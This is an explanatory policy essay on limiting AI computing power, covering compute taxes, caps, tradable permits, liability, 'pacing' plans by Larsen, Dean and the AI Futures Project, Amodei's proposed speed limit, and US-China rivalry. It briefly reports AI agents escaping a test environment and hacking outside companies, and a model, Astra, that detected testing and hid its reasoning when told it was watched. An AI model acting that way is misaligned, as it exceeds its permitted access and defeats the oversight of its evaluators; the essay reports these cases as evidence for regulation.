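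The leading companies could easily afford a tax of $350 million. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, so the tax would equal about two days of its sales. At the rate of investment reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), those four companies together spend that amount about every four hours.

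The same tax is heavy compared with the price of computing. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, value an H100 at $30,000. Spread over four years of continuous use, that is about 86 cents an hour, less than the tax. A company that ran a million such chips nonstop would owe almost $9 billion a year, most of it probably for serving customers and for experiments. The tax would thus affect everyday AI services more than the decision to start one very large run.

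The tax's effect on the frontier would also fade. At the pace of improvement Epoch AI assumed when it modelled long training runs, even a tax that doubled the cost of computation would set a company with a fixed budget back only about six months.

Faivre and Cen warn that a company may treat a tax as the price of permission and carry on. They think this matters most where the harm is irreversible, as with unsafe AI development. A modest tax could still pay for oversight. According to their figures, Congress set aside up to $10 million in the 2026 budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. The tax on a single training run of Grok 4's size would raise 35 times that amount.

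### Weitzman's case for a fixed quantity

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives a general economic theory of when to set a price and when to set a limit. A planner who knows everything can get the same result by setting the right price or the right quantity. The two differ only when the planner is unsure of the costs. A fixed price then leaves the quantity uncertain, and a fixed quantity may turn out too strict or too lax.

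His clearest example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them is wasteful, because some could do it more cheaply than others. But offering a price per flight is worse, because it might attract too few planes, which would be disastrous. *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2002) summarises the rule from this work. Under certain conditions, a fixed limit does better than a fixed tax when the harm from each extra unit rises more steeply than the cost of giving up each extra unit.

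Suppose a company's gain from another unit of computation falls by $1 million with each unit it uses. The government thinks that gain is equally likely to start at $10 million or $14 million. The first 4 units do no harm, but each further unit does $3 million more damage than the one before. If the government goes by the average starting gain of $12 million, it can cap the run at 6 units or charge $6 million per unit.

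| Size of the run, in units | Company's gain is low | Company's gain is high |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Under a cap of 6 units | 6 | 6 |
| Under a fixed tax of $6 million per unit | 4 | 8 |

The cap leaves the run half a unit from the best size, and the tax leaves it one and a half units away. With the high-gain company, the tax lets the run grow far into the dangerous range. If the damage per unit rose only a third as fast as the gain per unit fell, around the same average, the tax would do better, with an error of half a unit against one and a half for the cap.

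### Whether AI risk fits

On MIRI's view, AI looks like the steep case, because a larger run does little damage until some level of capability, past which a single run could kill everyone. But nobody knows where that level lies, so a government has to act on expected harm. Suppose the dangerous point could be anywhere between 10^26 and 10^31 FLOP, with each tenfold step equally likely to contain it. Then every tenfold increase in a run's size adds 20 percentage points to the chance of crossing it. Expected harm rises steadily instead of jumping at one point, which makes the argument for a fixed limit much weaker.

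The size of the harm may matter more than its shape. If each life is valued at only $1 million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $8 trillion. A tax that large would work as a ban, because no company could pay it. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion would set the tax at $8 million, which a large developer would hardly notice. Much of the disagreement over whether to tax or ban large clusters is therefore about how likely the catastrophe is.

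Two of Weitzman's side remarks support a limit over a tax for AI. He notes that where returns increase with scale, there may be no price that produces the quantity the planner wants. AI development could work this way. If the company with the best model wins most of the market, a training run slightly smaller than a rival's may be worth very little. A moderate tax would then change nothing, and a higher one would make the company give up entirely. He also observes that a price works less well when inspectors can easily check whether someone has exceeded a limit but cannot easily measure the exact amount. With AI, counting the chips in a building is simpler than logging every hour they run.

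Kaplow and Shavell propose a tax rate that rises with the harm, instead of a single rate or a single limit. In the example above, the government could charge nothing for the first 4 units and then raise the rate by $3 million with every further unit. The company would then choose 5.5 units if its gain was low and 6.5 if it was high, which is the best outcome in both cases. A limit is an extreme tax schedule, with a rate of zero up to the limit and a prohibitive rate above it. Weitzman had set graduated prices aside because complicated instructions are costly to draw up and hard to follow. Kaplow and Shavell reply that people already cope with graduated income tax.

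They also argue that uncertainty about the harm is no reason to prefer a limit, since the government can base the tax on expected harm. This is sound as far as it goes, but the government would have to estimate expected harm at every scale of training. With ordinary pollution, it can correct a bad estimate by watching what happens and changing the rate. It could not do that here if the first serious error was fatal.

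### The first developer and the ones who follow

A tax per chip-hour charges every developer the same for the same amount of computing, even though some may create more risk than others. The first company to reach a new level of capability does not know how its model will behave. If nothing terrible happens, the next company to train a similar model takes less risk, and it may be able to use safeguards that others have since developed. A uniform tax therefore charges the first company too little and the later ones too much. The first company also has the most to gain from going ahead, so it is the hardest to deter.

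Later developers can also cause harm, because they may be less careful and because each additional owner of a dangerous model creates another opportunity for theft or misuse. The objection is strongest for the risk of losing control of a new kind of system and weaker for risks that grow with the number of copies.

One reply is to make the rate rise with scale. If the rate per hour were proportional to the size of the run and reached $1 at 5 x 10^26 FLOP, the tax on a run of 10^24 FLOP would be about $1,400. The tax on a run of 5 x 10^27 FLOP, ten times the size of Grok 4's, would be about $35 billion, or more than half of Anthropic's annual revenue. Small projects would hardly notice the tax, but it would give the largest developers a strong reason to stop growing.

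A rising rate creates a loophole, because a company could halve its total bill by splitting one run into two equal runs. To close it, the authorities would have to add up related runs, including later training of the same model. Scale is also an imperfect guide to which company will reach a new level of capability first, because better methods could let a company get there with a smaller run than its rivals had already completed.

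A government could instead add a surcharge for any run larger than the largest one completed so far. Kaplow and Shavell discuss a related difficulty with pollution from many factories, where the right rate for each depends on how much the others emit. Each factory has to estimate the total when it makes its own decision, because the authorities have not yet added up everyone's emissions. AI developers would similarly have to guess at their rivals' secret plans to estimate their surcharge. Advance registration would help, since the government could tell each company its rate before the run began.

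### Tradable permits

Permits can cap total use while letting a market allocate it. In a cap-and-trade system, a government issues a set number of allowances, and companies that need fewer can sell the rest. Bornstein and Bedi adapt this idea to AI, but chiefly to save energy and help smaller companies compete. Their system covers inference but not training, because they think a general cap would be unrealistic and would harm research. The training runs that worry MIRI would therefore need no permits.

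The government would hand out the allowances free of charge by a formula:

allowances = computation the company uses x efficiency benchmark x adjustment factor

The benchmark is the power that a reasonably efficient company needs per operation. Because a company's allowance grows with its own use, the formula rewards efficiency without fixing total computation. The paper's mathematical model does predict lower use. A company in the model weighs better performance against cost and chooses

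x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

operations, where a is the running cost per operation, b is the price of a permit and k describes how quickly performance improves with more computation. Without permits, b is zero. If k is 1 and a permit costs as much as running the operation, the company uses 29% less computation. The result depends on the assumed curve, which leaves out any race to build the best model.

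A permit market designed for safety would have to cover training and set a firm total, but trading would then become a problem. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever factory emits it. Computing power is different, because a hundred runs of 10^25 FLOP may be fairly safe while a single run of 10^27 FLOP is not, yet both need the same number of permits. The richest company could buy up everyone's allowance and do the run the cap was meant to prevent. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds more generally that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the regulated activities are not perfect substitutes. A permit market for AI would therefore also need a limit on the size of each run.

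### Liability

Liability makes the developer pay after harm occurs, so nobody has to set a tax rate in advance. Aguirre wants liability alongside his caps and would make it heavier for stronger systems, up to strict liability for the most dangerous. A developer facing such liability has a reason to build narrower or less autonomous systems, and to spend money on safety as long as the spending reduces its expected liability by more than it costs. Kaplow and Shavell cite a finding that strict liability does better than either a fixed tax or a fixed limit when harm is uncertain.

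Such results assume that the company can pay. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $8 trillion in damage. The expected harm to the world is $8 billion. The company can lose only the $100 billion it has, so its expected loss is $100 million, or one-eightieth as much. A disaster ten times worse would not increase the company's expected loss. If the disaster caused human extinction, nobody would be left to award or receive damages.

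Liability could still make developers more careful about smaller accidents, and some of that care would probably reduce the chance of larger ones. Compulsory insurance would make more money available for damages and give insurers a reason to inspect their clients, but no insurer could cover a global catastrophe. Criminal penalties, which some current bills include, apply to executives personally, but they too come after the harm. Bornstein and Bedi mention a deposit that a developer would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period. The deposit could not exceed what the company can raise, but it would be due before the model's release, when a large enough sum could still persuade the company not to go ahead.

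## The case for limiting what large clusters are used for

The same chips can serve customers, test a model for flaws or train its successor, so a ban on large clusters or a tax on chips affects all of these uses. Some people who want to slow the development of stronger AI would therefore leave the clusters running and restrict only the work that makes models more capable. Rodriguez (2026) explains in a podcast episode for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that governments could stop companies tomorrow from building anything stronger, and people could keep using today's chatbots exactly as before.

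MIRI's draft would also let owners run existing models, but it would halt frontier training and subject every cluster of more than 16 H100s to inspection. The proposals in this section would mostly slow frontier research rather than end it, and they target the few companies that do it.

Supporters call this "pacing". In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. About a week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) defined pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when AI above a given level of capability appears in a country or the world. They write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and proposes policy.

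Some company leaders say they want to slow down too. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a company that holds back alone loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Rodriguez expects this disadvantage to grow as AI takes over AI research, because a one-month pause could then leave a company several months behind. She concludes that someone has to set rules for all the companies.

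IFP, an American think tank, would now prepare rules on what large clusters can be used for, and apply them only if they become necessary. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff into serving customers, building new applications or making further automation safer. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that without preparation, a public backlash could lead to poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centers.

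### Compute reallocation, step by step

Larsen and Dean published the most detailed plan of this kind on 17 November 2026. It has four steps:

1. The company logs every workload. Each entry gives the hours of chip time, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also includes the code and data, with pointers to any other jobs or AI agents that it started. For a customer's request, it records the model, the amount of text and whether the exchange later feeds into training.
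2. The company converts the hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and adds them up. AI classifiers and human reviewers label each workload as capabilities work or not. The company also estimates how much of its hardware stood idle.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
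4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Capabilities work includes anything that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety. The main examples are experimenting with algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and any internal use of AI to support these. Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition, but argue that the exact line matters little as long as nobody can use the exempt computing power to make large advances in capabilities.

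In one example, a company without pacing uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and another 2% for customer requests that feed into training, for a total of 66%. Other customer requests take 19%, classifiers that detect misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. With pacing, the capabilities share falls to 20% and customers get 51%.

To estimate the effect on a large training run, suppose a company owns a million H100s, runs them at 40% utilisation and puts the whole share into one run of 5 x 10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's. Actual runs would take longer because companies split their research computing among many experiments.

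| Share of the million chips | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15 days |
| 66%, without pacing | 22 days |
| 20%, with pacing | 73 days |
| 6%, the audit error discussed below | 8 months |

Pacing slows the run by a factor of 3.3, but only while the company's fleet stays the same size. A company that doubled its fleet every year would be using as much computing on capabilities as before after about 21 months, without ever exceeding 20%. A limit on shares therefore has to keep tightening, or somebody has to adjust it to the progress models make.

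### How far an auditor could trust the numbers

Larsen and Dean think the basic method is too weak to verify a real slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but the estimate isn't based on a trial. If the 6% is a share of all the company's computing power, the company in the table could hide 60,000 H100s, about as many as it would need to train a second Grok 4 in eight months. That would seriously violate MIRI's ban, but it would be tolerable under a plan that only aims to slow research down, since actual capabilities work would rise from 20% to 26%, still far below 66%.

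Proponents of these limits worry most that a company will cheat by using outside computing power or by mislabelling capabilities research. Neither requires an outright lie, because staff with a target to meet can settle one doubtful case after another in the company's favour. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or employees might conspire without the executives' knowledge.

Larsen and Dean would therefore make it legally risky to publish false numbers. Companies would first include the numbers in the safety framework they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later move them to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. A chief executive and board who could be liable for a false figure would have reason to check it themselves.

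### The AI Futures Project's four options

Lifland, Larsen, Dean and their colleagues had already listed four ways for the United States to pace its own companies. They call the proposals tentative and say they spent most of a week on them.

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would stop improving frontier models, including those they use only internally. To enforce this, the government could make them spend all their computing power on running models for outside customers.
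- **Minimum shares.** Companies would spend at least, for example, 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety work that they publish.
- **An age rule.** Companies could automate AI research only with models that had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
- **A risk limit.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government would set a maximum.

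None of these options limits how many chips a company may own or connect. The researchers would begin with the pause as a stopgap and then adopt either the minimum shares or the age rule. They describe all three as imperfect proxies for the risk they want to reduce.

The minimum shares are stricter than Larsen and Dean's example, leaving at most 5% of computing power for everything else, including capabilities research. They also avoid the hardest part of the later plan, because auditors would not have to decide which research counts as safety work. Auditors would only check that the company had published all the code and results from the share reserved for published research, with limited exceptions. A company would have little reason to put a valuable new training method into work that its rivals will read, and outsiders could spot a flagrant violation. The government would track progress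 with a combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and adjust the shares to match, which would address the problem of growing fleets.

The researchers regard the risk limit as the ideal system if a government could run it well. It would reward companies for agreeing to use safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient, and let them move faster when they had strong evidence of safety. But risk estimates are subjective, so this option is the most vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. Under the proposal's example limit of 1% existential risk per month, a company that stayed at the limit for a year would create a risk of about 11%, which shows how much would depend on the number the government chose.

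Lifland and colleagues say the government could require pacing now, with essentially no further preparation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that no statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. Congress would have to pass a new law, and the commenter doubts it could do so in time.

The researchers also respond to the worry that slowing AI development at home would let China win. Chinese companies learn from American ones by training on the output of their models and by stealing algorithms and weights. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This would slow China only as long as its companies depended on American work, and the researchers want the domestic slowdown to lead to an international agreement as early as possible.

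### Amodei's outline for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, in a passage quoted by The Indian Express in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

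*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Evaluators with nearly the same access as employees would work inside each company. The authorities could also stop any model that reached a set level of capability without matching safety and security measures.

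Amodei prefers this kind of blocking to caps on computing power, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to him. Rodriguez, like MIRI, warns that better algorithms weaken such caps.

But she also explains why blocking is difficult. OpenAI's model Astra detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Blocking also tends to come after a dangerous model exists, when hackers could steal it.

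The speed limit depends less on tests. It addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without needing people. Amodei says today's models cannot do this by themselves but may be able to soon. After a company finished a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve the next generation. Researchers would study the new model during the wait, which the responsible agency could extend. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

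A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six generations a year, even if training took no time. The nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggest would allow little more than one a year. Neither rule limits how much each generation could improve on the last, and a company could still use older models for research during the wait.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has begun with a much shorter wait of 14 days. The company also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved staff into security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. In the same month, the safety nonprofit METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast because of help from AI.

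### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei's concern about authoritarian states is a strong argument against an American pause that China does not join. It applies to a worldwide halt, like the one in MIRI's draft, only if such a halt cannot be agreed or enforced. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead is large enough to make the problem manageable.

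The benefits of AI are also a weaker argument against a pause that leaves existing models running, although people would lose whatever stronger models could have done for medicine and science. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether companies can build far more capable AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes they can, or of how Anthropic would notice in time if he were wrong. MIRI's researchers think nobody knows how to do it, so in their view, reaching the same level of capability more slowly would leave most of the danger in place unless someone used the extra time to work out how to do it safely.

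### Replies from rivals and supporters of a ban

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could change as confidence in safety methods grew, and companies would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI considers perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, the most promising basis for these thresholds. The thresholds would therefore depend on the models themselves, not on how companies divide their computing power.

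OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and that its pause in September hurt it competitively. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) had already committed the company to seeking mandatory national rules based on capability. Other companies have not slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google has released four frontier models since mid-October.

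Supporters of a ban replied that slowing down is not enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Sanders as saying that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes.

Common Dreams also collected objections from AI safety specialists. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short and that nothing in Amodei's outline would stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is today. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose. They warn that companies could then continue to act dangerously with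 official approval. Their objection is stronger against blocking individual models than against limits on computing shares, which apply regardless of test results.

Others doubt the company's motives. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with much of the essay, but says the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. A rule can be good even if a company benefits from it, but the company's interest is a good reason to have someone else write the details. Amodei wants the rules in law and would let states go further than the federal government in most areas.

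### Access to the work

An inspector can count chips without learning what a company is working on. To decide whether a workload is capabilities research, an auditor needs the company's code, its data and often its conversations with customers. These are among the industry's most valuable secrets. Some customers also have contracts under which the company keeps no record of their conversations. For those customers, Larsen and Dean's logs would contain the amount of text but no transcript, so the auditor would have to infer what the work was.

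Early experience with embedded evaluators suggests that companies will resist giving full access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted evaluators, but Mowshowitz reports that neither shows them everything an employee would see, partly to protect its intellectual property. He also expects companies to game written risk reports if they want to.

Supporters have several answers. Amodei argues that evaluators based permanently inside a company can check whether it follows its stated practices. Larsen and Dean rely on random samples, extra auditing and legal liability. The AI Futures Project's publication rule makes secrecy itself the violation. Technical methods for confirming that a chip is only running a finished model could eventually reduce the need for trust.

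The AI Futures Project's minimum share for outside customers is probably the easiest of these rules to check, because customers have their own records of what they bought. But customers can use a model for AI research too, so a company could get around the rule by selling computing time to a friendly firm that did the research on its behalf. Auditors would have to look into the largest customers as well.

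### A sudden return to full speed

A company or government that abandoned the limits would still have all its chips. In the example above, a million H100s could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in about 15 days. That is roughly the interval between two of Larsen and Dean's disclosures, so the training might be over before the report was published.

The pacing proposals deal with this danger mainly through detection. Evaluators inside the company would not have to wait for the next report, and the company would find it hard to hide that it had taken half its chips away from customers. Within one country, the government could then block the training, a power Amodei wants it to have. MIRI's draft carries a similar risk because it also leaves large clusters intact at monitored sites. But it would stop frontier research, whereas a company under pacing would keep its research teams, its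 newest methods and a recent model to start from.

The danger is greater between rival governments. If one decided to break an agreement, it could expel the inspectors and tell its companies to ignore their customers, and the other would have only weeks to respond.

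## The case against limiting computing power

Some opponents of limits think AI is safe. Others think it is dangerous but that limiting computing power is the wrong remedy, often because they doubt that the amount of computation is a good enough measure of danger. Many would object even to a limit that worked as intended, because they expect it to make useful work more expensive, give rival countries an advantage, give governments too much power, and lead to a sudden jump in AI when it ended.

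### The cost to other users

Albrecht argues that a charge on AI computing would raise costs for everyone who depends on it, from drug developers to weather forecasters. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, expects such a charge to discourage small firms most. It also hopes that AI will revive productivity growth. American output per hour often grew by more than 3% a year in the 1960s, while the Congressional Budget Office projects 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035. If AI raised growth to 3% a year, output per hour would be about 17% higher after ten years than on the current projection.

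Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects to treating computing like cigarettes, which governments tax to discourage smoking. AI already contributes to medicine, translation and engineering, and people keep finding new uses for it.

Both think tanks argue against a tax on all AI computing, and their case is weaker against a limit on large clusters. A laboratory with ten H100s is below MIRI's limit. A weather service with more chips could keep running them at a monitored site, with some inconvenience. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) guesses that registering and inspecting AI chips would raise their price by a few percent. He adds that the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, so a 5% increase would offset about seven weeks of that decline.

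His guess leaves out the largest loss, which is whatever stronger models would have done for medicine and science. Exemptions for specialised systems, such as those in MIRI's draft, would prevent only part of that loss.

ITIF also predicts that companies would move their investment abroad, with Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as likely destinations. This is a good objection to a tax in one country, but the United States has some control over where advanced chips go. In November 2026, it began to require licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But the rule exempts companies with American headquarters, which a domestic limit would affect most. President Trump said the same week that he would not let American companies build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi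 and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he enforced that, American companies could not escape a domestic limit by moving.

### Rivalry as a two-player game

A country that limits itself may lose its lead to one that does not, which is part of why Amodei rejects a pause. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that every month counted, as quoted by 80,000 Hours. According to an essay on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, many participants believe that the winner might gain unassailable military dominance and that the loser could face annihilation in a war. The essay nevertheless argues that the race is misguided.

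A simple game shows the incentives. The United States and China each choose whether to limit AI training or race. Suppose winning adds 10 points to a country's score, losing subtracts 10, and a catastrophe subtracts 100 from both scores. If both race, they are equally likely to win. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if one country races, 8% if both do, and zero if neither does. These numbers are only illustrative. Each cell gives the American score first.

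| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States limits** | 0, 0 | −15, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, −15 | −8, −8 |

Whatever China does, the United States scores more by racing. It gets 5 instead of 0 if China limits itself, and −8 instead of −15 if China races. China has the same incentives, so the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and score −8, although both would score 0 if they both limited themselves.

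Verification can change the best choice. Suppose the countries agree to limit training, and each will start racing again if it catches the other cheating. If q is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating is worth

−8q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 13q

and keeping the agreement is worth 0. Cheating stops paying once q is above 5/13, or about 38%. Sanctions would lower that figure. But inspectors have to catch the cheat early enough for the other country to recover, because proof that a rival has already won is worth nothing.

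AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who could examine hardware and question employees would make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. If so, the chance of detection at declared sites would probably be well above 38%, though someone would still have to find any undeclared sites.

The best choice also depends on how dangerous each government thinks the race is, so two people who agree about the incentives can still disagree about whether to race. If the risks are three times as high, at 15% and 24%, racing alone scores −5, and each country would keep to a limit as long as it expected the other to do the same. If they are four times as high, at 20% and 32%, each country does better by limiting itself even if the other races.

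A mutual limit is less attractive to a country that is ahead. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning if both countries race. Racing is worth 6 points to it before counting the risk of catastrophe. At an 8% risk, racing is worth −2 points, so the United States still prefers a mutual limit. If the risk is below 6%, it would rather race, even with perfect verification.

### How far ahead the United States is

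China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. Across dozens of tests, its best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, 80,000 Hours reports. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much. Based on computing power alone, researchers would expect Chinese models to be 13 months behind.

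Much of the difference comes from distillation, which means training on the output of American models. IFP estimates that this closes about half the gap, which is equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. These companies also depend on American chips, which will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. They buy some of these chips legally and smuggle in others, but most often they rent them in data centers abroad.

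These figures are consistent with MIRI's estimate that a Chinese company might catch up about six months after an American halt. Pulling ahead would be harder because the company would have no stronger model to learn from. A newsletter article, *America First*, asks whether the United States could slow down without China doing the same, since no other country can produce a frontier model.

The stricter the limit the United States adopts alone, the more of its lead over China it would lose. If American companies cut capabilities research from 66% to 20% of their computing power, as in Larsen and Dean's example, and Chinese companies stayed at 66%, a 16-fold American advantage in research computing would shrink to about fivefold. If the United States alone adopted MIRI's training cap, its advantage in large training runs would disappear, because even a modest Chinese cluster could exceed the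 cap.

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander argues that safety rules would not make America lose its lead, and describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production, and accepts that its models may lag until then. A critical reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, summarises his estimate that safety regulation adds at most 1–2% to training costs. That estimate does not apply to a limit on computing power, which could reduce frontier training by two-thirds or more.

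China's experience suggests that regulation need not ruin an AI industry. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), China introduced the world's most detailed AI rules over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. But those rules mostly require companies to register and test their models, which is much less restrictive than a cap on training.

### Where the two governments stand

Neither the United States nor China proposed a limit on its own computing power in its statements around their autumn 2026 summits. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel to communicate about incidents. China's State Council confirmed both but kept the term AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which set the next exchange for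 November.

Shortly before that month's summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models before release and communicate about serious incidents. The plan included no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account mentions no limit on computing power. CNA reports that Trump told other leaders at the same summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The next day, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but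 did not say what they would contain or when they would apply.

Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government included this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the November talks produced no published limit.

Washington does restrict China's access to computing power. The new chip rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips outside China, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent considers an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the game above, a government with this view has little reason to accept a mutual limit unless it becomes more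 worried about the race itself.

American policy could still change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and one of their representatives, Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

### Surveillance and the power of governments

A government can enforce a limit only if it knows who owns the chips and, for most proposals, what the owners are doing with them. Opponents fear that officials would keep and extend the monitoring powers this requires. In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China that some opponents called an "Orwellian dystopia". Chip factories, their customers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips, and either government could eventually disable the chips in data centers.

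Alexander replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and most people are unaffected. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check their customers, and says he heard no complaints about it from the people who now object to Plan A.

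The comparison with medicines is reasonable for chip factories, which are few and belong to large companies. It is less convincing for the power to switch off chips. No drug regulator lets a foreign government close domestic pharmacies, and an official with such a switch could use it against a political opponent as easily as against a dangerous training run. The comparison also does not cover MIRI's plans to restrict research and track researchers, which intrude much more directly on people's lives.

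Alexander says nobody would need a licence for a laptop or phone. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. If production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would consider capping production with tradable permits or redesigning the chips so that they could not train AI.

Critics reply that graphics and AI depend on the same kind of mathematics. A chip that can do one but not the other may need software that checks what its owner is doing, which is the surveillance that Alexander says the plan avoids. Critics also expect manufacturers to design chips just below any legal limit, forcing regulators to keep extending it to more chips. American export controls offer some evidence for this. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics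 cards that fell just under the limits. Defenders of chip rules answer that specialised AI chips differ enough from gaming cards to leave a wide margin, and that laws often draw arbitrary lines.

A fixed limit would affect more people over time. If prices keep falling by 30% a year, computing power equal to MIRI's limit will drop from $500,000 in 2025 to about $14,000 in 2035. Many small firms and some hobbyists could then afford it. Governments could raise the limit as hardware became cheaper, but MIRI expects to lower it.

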